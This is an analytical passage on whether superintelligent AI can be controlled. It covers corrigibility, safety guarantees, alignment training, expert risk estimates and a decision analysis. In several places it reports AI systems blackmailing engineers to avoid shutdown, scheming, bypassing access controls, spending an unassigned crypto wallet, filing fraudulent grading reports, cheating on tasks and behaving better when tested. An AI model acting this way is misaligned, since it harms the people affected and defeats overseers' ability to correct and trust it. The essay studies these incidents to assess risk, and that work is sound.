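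This is a problem for very capable systems, because an AI that is right 99.9% of the time gains little by consulting somebody who errs 1% of the time. It gains more when a bad outcome would do far more harm than a good one would do good. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 1% chance of one worth −1,000. Acting without asking is then worth −0.1 on average, while asking first is worth about 7.9, even if the person errs 10% of the time. So the AI would still ask before doing anything it recognised as possibly disastrous.

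The assumption most likely to fail is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. A robot whose goal is a high test score, and which expects the person to forbid its method of getting one, gains nothing by asking. Almost any competing goal may be enough to cause trouble. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, gave models extra goals and realistic opportunities to pursue them covertly, and found substantial scheming even when the goal was as trivial as promoting mechanical pencils. The off-switch game is therefore a good answer only for an AI whose goal is to help people but which may have misread what they want.

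### Agents that put obedience first

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi tries to make an agent corrigible without relying on its doubts about its plan. He gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task.

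Weights enforce the order of the goals. Suppose the agent can never earn more than 10 points from the task and loses 1,000 for ignoring a shutdown order. Then no success at the task can make disobedience worthwhile, even if the agent is certain its plan is good. This fixes the case in the bottom row of the table above, where the confident robot had no reason to wait. Nayebi also extends the proof to long tasks and to agents that create other agents, and shows that the chance of a violation stays small if the agent has learned each goal with only small errors.

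That last condition is the hardest to meet. Developers train a neural network's behaviour as a whole, rather than installing goals one by one with a chosen weight for each, and they can't measure how far its idea of "deferring to people" would differ from theirs in situations nobody has seen yet. A capable agent also searches for high-scoring plans, so it tends to find cases where the score is wrong. For instance, it might leave the off switch working and tell no lies, but choose which true facts to mention so that nobody wants to press the switch. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general method can determine whether the result is still corrigible.

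### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the modeled world or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

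For an AI that sets the dose on an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that blood sugar must never fall to a dangerous level, and the verifier might prove that the chance of such a fall is under one in a million per year. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it needn't describe everything else about the patient. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution, perhaps by allowing for stronger reactions to insulin than doctors have ever seen.

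A guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it is based on. If the model for a system that doses insulin omits a common medicine that changes how people respond to insulin, a patient may die even though the proof is valid. A guarantee for an AI that runs companies or designs medicines would need a much larger world model, including how people react to persuasion and how rival firms behave.

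#### What cheap proofs change

Producing the proofs was itself a serious obstacle when Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal. One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but its developers needed about 20 person-years to prove that it meets its specification, an effort few companies would pay for.

Formal proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, when AI models wrote proofs of hard mathematical results in a form that a computer can check line by line. The checking program rejects any proof with a faulty step, so people can use proofs even from an AI that they suspect of bad intentions. This would likely help with control by improving the security around the AI. Developers could ask for proofs about the sandbox that contains a model, the monitor that watches it and the operating system beneath them both.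 All three are ordinary software with requirements that people can write down.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people decide what should be proved. Suppose a company asks for a program that never deletes a customer's file, and an AI supplies one with a flawless proof. The program could still overwrite the file with blanks. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a famous conjecture often fits on one line and experts agree on what it means. Nobody can state "this AI will not harm people" that precisely, and checking a proof can't show whether the world model it relies on matches the world. It would also be a mistake to let the AI write both the specification and the proof, since it could pick a specification that is easy to meet.

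Even if proofs become easy to produce, developers cannot prove that a trained AI model is itself safe if it is unsafe in rare situations, because only true statements can be proved. So far nobody has published a safety proof for a leading general-purpose model, and developers still rely on training, testing and monitoring.

### What training has achieved

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic trained its Claude models not to do this. In their main experiments, they gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it gave in to temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

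Anthropic first tried the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but it barely helped. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. In the most efficient training, the users faced the dilemmas rather than the AI. They asked for advice, and the AI gave thoughtful answers that fitted its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well.

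| Extra training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples, with ethical reasons | 22% | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many examples with reasons | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories (blackmail test only) | 65% | 19% |

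The advice examples contained only about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million in the larger set of temptations. The quality of the advice examples mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

These results are encouraging mainly because the advice examples were so unlike the test. A model that has practised refusing blackmail may have learned only to refuse blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models given the broader training. Training on the test can therefore make matters worse, because the test no longer reveals the model's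 tendency to misbehave, most of which remains.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of why documents help. They trained two models on different documents about how each was supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. An example of good behaviour is compatible with many principles, and the documents seem to affect which ones a model learns.

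Google's evidence is about a newer and stronger model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is a good result, but *AutoHoney* found that models usually behave better when they notice a test, which makes a pass weaker evidence that a model can be controlled. An outside test went less well. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 Argon agents never to give up on an impossible task, and the agents made unauthorised attempts to get information from a real organisation's website.

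Developers also differ widely in how often their agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes December tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which measured how often agents took a shortcut instead of doing a job properly. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Modern AI evidently doesn't behave well automatically, but frequent cheating can be avoided.

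### Where training has failed

Alignment training can leave gaps in unexpected places. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the test's story wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect the model then fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, so developers still have to make sure training rewards the right behaviour.

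Tests designed to find bad behaviour in AI models still find it. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including several of its own, and described the misbehaviour it found. It also cited a real case in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

OpenAI has supplied the most detailed record of failures outside staged tests. In September 2026 it began to publish cases under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By the middle of October there were 19. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes several of them:

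- An agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical.
- Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to complete a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".
- An AI that OpenAI used to grade other AIs tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

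In the first two cases the agent identified the ethical problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway, so a better understanding of human values wouldn't have been enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, attributes such behaviour to training. If an agent cheats and the automated grader doesn't notice, the agent still gets its reward, which makes that kind of cheating more likely. In the hospital case the grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

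Nineteen cases don't give a failure rate, because OpenAI runs a very large number of agents and can list only the cases it has found. The delay in finding them is more worrying for control. The agent spent the cryptocurrency on June 26, and OpenAI discovered this in September. People can't correct a system in time if they learn what it did more than two months later. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomes such defences but objects that they don't fix the underlying fault, which is that the models will finish a task by means their users have forbidden.

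Stronger monitoring looks like a workable defence so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list maintained by an evaluation group, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case on the list. But researchers have found that newer models are getting better at avoiding oversight.

### From present systems to much stronger ones

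All of these arguments apply to a superintelligence only if what works on present systems also works on much stronger ones. This is true even of the theoretical designs, because someone has to train the judge, the corrigible goals or the world model with methods that people have tried only on weaker AI.

There are good reasons to expect at least some of what works on today's models to carry over to stronger ones. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements each time, although Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about scale. Stronger models also understand instructions and moral reasons better, so they should make fewer honest mistakes about what people want. Developers can also approach superintelligence in steps, testing each model, fixing the problems they find and using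 it to help check the next. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not yet significantly speeding up the whole process. If that continues, developers will have some time to work this way.

The case against these arguments begins with Anthropic's earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations. It worked well enough while people mainly used Claude for conversation, but it was no longer sufficient once the models became agents that could use tools. That change was small compared with the arrival of a superintelligence. The problems have also persisted as models improved. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a journalist in 2026 that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

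Bengio's explanation gives a reason to expect worse. Training discourages only the cheating that a grader notices, and a more capable AI can cheat in ways that are harder to notice. Unless graders improve at least as fast as the models they grade, each generation will receive more reward for cheating than the last.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) identifies a deeper difficulty with AIs that could take control if they tried. Developers can safely test such an AI only in situations where it has no real chance of succeeding, but they need it to behave well in situations where it does. Similarly, a bank that has watched a cashier work honestly at the till for years still knows much less about what the cashier would do alone in an open vault. Carlsmith thinks people might solve this by making sure the AI isn't faking good behaviour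 in the safe situations, then studying how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another until they can predict it. *Teaching Claude Why* is an early example of that kind of study. Developers would still have to be right the first time when they predict how an AI will behave in a situation where it could take control.

The chance of reaching superintelligence safely in small steps depends on which failures people can recover from. Suppose ten generations of models separate us from superintelligence, and existing methods have a 95% chance of carrying over to each one. The chance that they carry over every time is only about 60%. But when Claude became an agent and Anthropic's methods failed, the company's researchers noticed and repaired them. If people could recover from a failure in any of the first eight generations, only the last two would have to go right, and the chance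 of that is about 90%. These figures are invented, and the real chance of methods carrying over could well be lower in the last generations than in the first.

Relying on small steps makes sense only while developers can tell, before each one, that they could recover from a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 is already several versions old, and Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

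## Estimating the chance that control will work

The arguments on both sides are inconclusive, but a regulator deciding whether a company may train a superintelligence still needs a rough estimate of how likely people are to keep control of it. The lack of proof either way is not a good reason to put the chance at 50%.

### Why "nobody knows" doesn't mean 50%

That shortcut relies on the principle of indifference, the philosophical rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how you list the possibilities, even when the evidence stays the same. If the list is "controllable" and "not controllable", the chance of control is one half. If it is "controllable now", "controllable after more research" and "never controllable", the chance of control at some point is two thirds.

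The principle can also give contradictory probabilities. In the earlier example of ten generations of models, giving each generation an independent 50% chance of being controllable implies a chance of about 0.1% that people control all ten. But the claim that people control all ten is also either true or false, so the same principle gives it a 50% chance.

We can give a tossed coin a 50% chance of landing heads because coins are symmetrical and people have tossed many of them. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Ignorance alone doesn't justify an estimate of 50%, though someone might still arrive at that number after weighing the arguments.

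### Giving a range

An imprecise probability is a range used instead of a single number. A person who puts the chance that control will work at 20% to 80% thinks the evidence is compatible with any figure in that range and rules out any figure outside it.

The two ends of a probability range correspond to the prices at which someone would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if control works. Someone whose range is 20% to 80% would buy the ticket for less than $20 and sell it for more than $80, but would do neither at $50. Someone confident that the chance is exactly 50% would buy at $45 or sell at $55.

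It makes sense to give a range for the chance that control will work. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improving AI is likely to turn out. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood of losing control "unusually ambiguous".

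The ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary, as a single figure is, but a range of 20% to 80% at least doesn't suggest that anybody can tell 50% from 55%. A more practical difficulty is that a wide range may not settle which action is best. Choosing 0% to 100% to be safe is also a mistake. No test result can change a probability of 0% or 100%, so a range that includes both never narrows.

### From three questions to an estimate

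For control to work, a method must exist, people must find it in time and AI developers must use it. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions are met, so multiplying the three gives the chance that control will work. The figures below are invented.

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a method exist? | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| If so, will people find it in time? | 30% | 50% | 70% |
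| If they find it, will developers use it? | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Chance that control will work** | **9%** | **30%** | **60%** |

Splitting the estimate up shows which improvements would help most. With the middle column's figures, a proof that a method exists would raise the chance of control from 30% to 37.5%, while extra research time that raised the second figure to 70% would bring it to 42%. With other starting figures, the proof could help more, so people who disagree have good reason to compare their answers to each question before they argue about the total.

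Different assumptions about a few probabilities can change the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of several thousand. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines such probabilities into illustrative scenarios. One gives a 73% chance of catastrophe, close to the 70% estimate of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Another gives about 0.01%, close to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic.

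#### Losing control is different from everyone dying

Most published estimates are of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, rather than the probability that control fails. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that losing control wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet.

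The chance that control fails can be much higher than p(doom). In the middle column above, control fails 70% of the time if somebody builds a superintelligence. If there is a 60% chance that somebody does build one, and a 50% chance that losing control of it kills everyone, the probability that everyone dies this way is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. So a person can consistently believe that control would probably fail and that humanity will probably survive. An estimate of p(doom) would also have to include the chance of extinction while people remain in control, for example if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a disease.

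### What surveys of AI researchers have found

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 participants. Different participants answered different versions of the question about extinction. In the broadest version, which set no deadline, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the median alone is a poor summary of what researchers think.

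The wording also affected the answers. Henry (2026) notes in *Whatever the Odds* that between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts put the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Asking for the probability of a named disaster does put it in people's minds, but open-ended questions can lead people to leave out a risk they take seriously. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that used open-ended questions. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may well write about job losses or misinformation when asked about AI's harms, so the 3% in that headline isn't a low estimate of the risk.

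Survey estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times as high as the researchers' mean. People who worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

AI Impacts collected its answers before the agents of 2026 existed, so they are badly out of date. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But a person might favor that policy whether they put the risk at 5% or 90%.

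#### Why the experts disagree

Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, mostly academics, and asked how much they agreed with nine statements, but didn't ask them for a probability.

The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, including many who thought the risks were overstated.

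Field also found that the least worried participants knew the least about AI safety research. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Among participants who knew about it, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

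Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. But worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety, so worry could lead to familiarity instead. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part. Safety researchers were a small part of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

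He then gave each participant one of four short articles to read. Their opinions barely changed, whether the article was a dramatic forecast of superintelligence or an ordinary news story that didn't mention extinction. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether people will change their minds, but the result suggests that the disagreement won't disappear once everybody has heard the arguments.

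### Estimates from individuals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, is close to certain of catastrophe. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but gives no percentage. Field cites an estimate of 99% from Yampolskiy, which is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's admission that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the risk at 75% if nobody slows down as AI approaches and passes human level.

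In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) adds that he isn't claiming precision, but means that several of the most fundamental debates about AI safety remain unresolved. An unresolved debate doesn't by itself make the odds even, for the reasons given above, but Irving has other grounds for pessimism. His figure is better read as a rough judgement that neither outcome is unlikely, which a range such as 20% to 80% might convey better.

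Several people at AI companies have also given figures, though they were answering quite different questions. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70%, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports a figure from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

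| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, caused by AI or by people and states | None |
| Neel Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
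| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | None, though he thinks the next two to ten years will decide it |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures is a common error. The average is about 27%, taking the middle of Amodei's range, but it isn't an estimate of any one risk, because the figures assume different conditions and cover different periods. Williams might give a much lower figure for a world with a slowdown, and Hubinger a higher one for a longer period. None of the six is an estimate of whether control will work. Even one person's figures may not be comparable. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat above 50%.

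Some experts avoid giving a figure. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Henry describes a later lecture in which Christiano declined to give a number and said the danger was plausible enough to prepare for, whether the probability was 5%, 50% or 90%. That judgment is enough to justify preparing, but not to decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back.

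#### Counting the same evidence twice

Another common error is to count experts as independent when they share a source. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models, and their answers clustered tightly around 10%. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys. Adding the models' answers to the human surveys would count those surveys again.

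The error can be large. Suppose a good argument justifies doubling someone's odds that control will fail, which raises their estimate from 50% to 67%. If they then hear the same argument from four more experts and double the odds each time, the estimate rises to 97% with no new evidence. Human experts who have read the same essays or worked in the same laboratory may still have separate evidence, since each may have checked the argument or seen something new. A decision-maker should ask each of them what they have seen that the others haven't.

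### The case for a low estimate

Some forecasters, like LeCun, are sceptical. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Kauk cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave estimates about a tenth as high as those of specialists. Superforecasters are good at judging evidence, but they earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, often about events with many precedents.

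*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes an argument for scepticism from Pinker, a psychologist. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can grow from animals to humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, a superintelligence would need time and equipment to learn how to defeat people, and they might notice.

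Alexander replies that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good argument that progress should stop just below human level. He adds that Pinker doubted such progress in 2022, when models failed at sums as easy as two trophies plus one, which the next generation could do. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI won't surpass people, but a weaker one to the claim that people could still control it, because the need for experiments might slow even a very capable AI. However, an AI that attacks computer systems can run its experiments in seconds.

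Other sceptics focus on motives. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, which makes their warnings weaker evidence but doesn't show that the risk is low. MIRI, which sells no AI, is more pessimistic than the companies are.

Doubters and believers can both check whether people who have studied the subject have already answered their arguments, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). His own early objections, such as that AI doesn't want anything, were the first that came to mind, and he later found that replies to them already existed. Those replies may be wrong, but an estimate that ignores them isn't worth much. Gowers remains too uncertain to argue for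 any particular position.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic set out three possibilities for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe.

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and there is little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

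Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the same idea as a scale of difficulty, from trivial, through problems as hard as building a steam engine or reaching the Moon, to impossible. A person can assign a probability to each level of difficulty, which is more informative than a yes or no on whether control will work. Anthropic didn't claim to know which scenario was true, and it planned research to find out.

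Anthropic's staff have not sounded optimistic since. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% came in September 2026, the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. That month, Veiga reports, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

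The strong form of the optimistic scenario of 2023 now looks unlikely, because the safety training of that period stopped being sufficient once models became agents. The intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are much harder to tell apart, because today's mix of successes and failures fits both.

### How much a test should change an estimate

A test is informative only if controllable and uncontrollable systems would get different results. Let *p* be the probability that a system is controllable before the test, *a* the share of controllable systems that pass, and *b* the share of uncontrollable systems that pass. After a pass, the probability becomes

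*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

Suppose a laboratory starts with a 50% estimate that its system can be controlled, and 95% of controllable systems would pass its test. If 80% of uncontrollable systems would pass too, a pass raises the estimate only to 54%. If only 10% of them would pass, the estimate rises to 90%. The table also shows how the two ends of a 20% to 80% range change.

| Estimate before the test | After passing, if 80% of uncontrollable systems pass | After passing, if 10% of uncontrollable systems pass |
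|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 70% |
| 50% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

The weak test shifts the range slightly and leaves it as wide as before. The strong test narrows it to between 70% and 97%. A regulator shown a pass should therefore ask how many dangerous systems would also have passed. That is hard to measure, because nobody has uncontrollable superintelligences to run the test on, and a capable AI may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI, and the most important improvement here would be a lower *b*.

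Failing the weak test lowers the estimate from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than the rise to 54% for passing it. Henry quotes Nanda making a similar point about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

Running a weak test repeatedly helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes on the test above would raise the estimate from 50% to 85%. But if an uncontrollable system passes because it recognises tests, it will probably pass all ten, so the last nine passes add almost no evidence.

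Treating a missing proof as evidence is a similar mistake, because nobody would expect to have a proof yet either way.

### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

Irving believes the main disputes won't be settled until it is too late to change course, for reasons he gave in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast. All the evidence about alignment methods comes from models that are below human level in important respects. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, and nobody has data from beyond that point. Developers can repeat an experiment that produces a weak model, but they may be unable to undo a serious alignment failure.

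He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where around 2022 his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. It did so fairly well, but when they trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Its good behaviour hadn't carried over to a new kind of task. Irving also recalled that he and Amodei had sketched their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew, and Irving doubted it. They still disagree, though AI has changed enormously since then.

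Irving thinks that *a* and *b* in the formula will stay close together for every test that developers can run before superintelligence. The case against him is that people can design tests for which they differ. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to quantify the chance that each of the most promising control strategies will succeed. Researchers can also imitate the phase shift on a small scale, for instance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. Irving's organisation, Resolution, plans scaled-down experiments and mathematical models of the problems that arise above human level, so he presumably expects to learn something from them. Some disputes about AI have also largely ended, such as the one over whether language models can do mathematics.

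That last dispute ended because anyone could watch a model solve the problems, but nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take control if it had the chance. Small experiments also leave open whether the full-sized system will behave like the small one. Irving seems right that full agreement won't come in time, but new evidence can still change the estimates, and it can probably lower them more than it can raise them. A convincing demonstration that a control method fails once the AI becomes more capable than its supervisor could come early and justify a sharp drop. Success in the same experiment would justify a smaller rise, because the method would still be untested on a system that could take control.

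## Comparing the outcomes of building, researching first and never building

To decide whether to build a superintelligence, a decision-maker has to estimate whether control will work and also compare how good success would be with how bad failure would be. For example, most people would refuse a haircut with a 1% chance of killing them, but accept an operation with the same risk if it cured a fatal disease.

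### The decision table

Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth 0, a controlled superintelligence is worth 100, and losing control is worth −400. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. They make losing control four times as bad as controlled superintelligence is good.

The result of each choice depends on which of three states the world is in. In state A, control works with today's methods. In state B, it works only after more research. In state C, it never works, because no method exists, people won't find one in time, or they won't use it.

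| | A: control works now | B: control works only after more research | C: control never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | −400 | −400 |
| **Research first** | 90 | 90 | −49 on average |
| **Never build** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researching first means building only if the research concludes that people can control the system. The delay costs 10 points, so success is worth 90. In state C, the research should show that control fails, in which case nobody builds and people lose only the 10 points. But the research may instead end in a false pass, and then people build a system that they can't control. If uncontrollable systems pass 10% of the time, the average result in state C is

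0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−400) = −49.

A choice's expected value is the sum of the figures in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its state. Someone who gives A a 10% chance, B 40% and C 50% gets −350 for building now, 20.5 for researching first and 0 for never building, so researching first is best.

### Break-even risk

The break-even risk is the probability of losing control at which two courses of action are equally good. If *r* is the chance that people would lose control after building now, then building now and never building are equal when

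100(1 − *r*) − 400*r* = 0,

which gives *r* = 20%. Below that, building now is better than never building.

Research first allows for much more pessimism. If *c* is the probability of state C, research first and never building are equal when

90(1 − *c*) − 49*c* = 0,

so *c* = 90/139, or about 65%. That is the chance that control never works. The chance of actually losing control is then only about 6.5%, because the research catches nine uncontrollable systems in ten.

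Building now beats research first only if today's methods are almost certain to work. The chance of A has to be above 98% if the alternative is B, and above 97% if the alternative is C. The models of 2026 that broke into other people's computers make it hard to be that confident that today's methods would work on a superintelligence.

The choice between research first and never building is closer. The previous section's invented estimates of the chance that control will work were 9%, 30% and 60%, which make the chance of C 91%, 70% and 40%. Research first is worth −36 points if the chance that control will work is 9%, −7 if it is 30% and 34 if it is 60%. Two people who agree on every figure in the table could therefore still disagree about what to do, because they estimate that chance differently.

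They could also disagree because they trust the research to different degrees.

| Share of uncontrollable systems that pass | Average result of research first in state C | Research first beats never building if the chance of C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 90% |
| 10% | −49 | 65% |
| 50% | −205 | 31% |
| 80% | −322 | 22% |

If 80% of uncontrollable systems pass, the limit is close to the 20% for building now. Research that rarely leads anyone to stop differs little from building after a delay. A laboratory that wants permission to do research first should therefore have to show that its research could lead to a decision not to build.

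### What it costs to try and fail

In state C, researching first loses an average of 49 points, 40 from false confidence and 9 from wasted effort. False confidence causes the larger loss unless the research is reliable enough to pass no more than 2.4% of uncontrollable systems.

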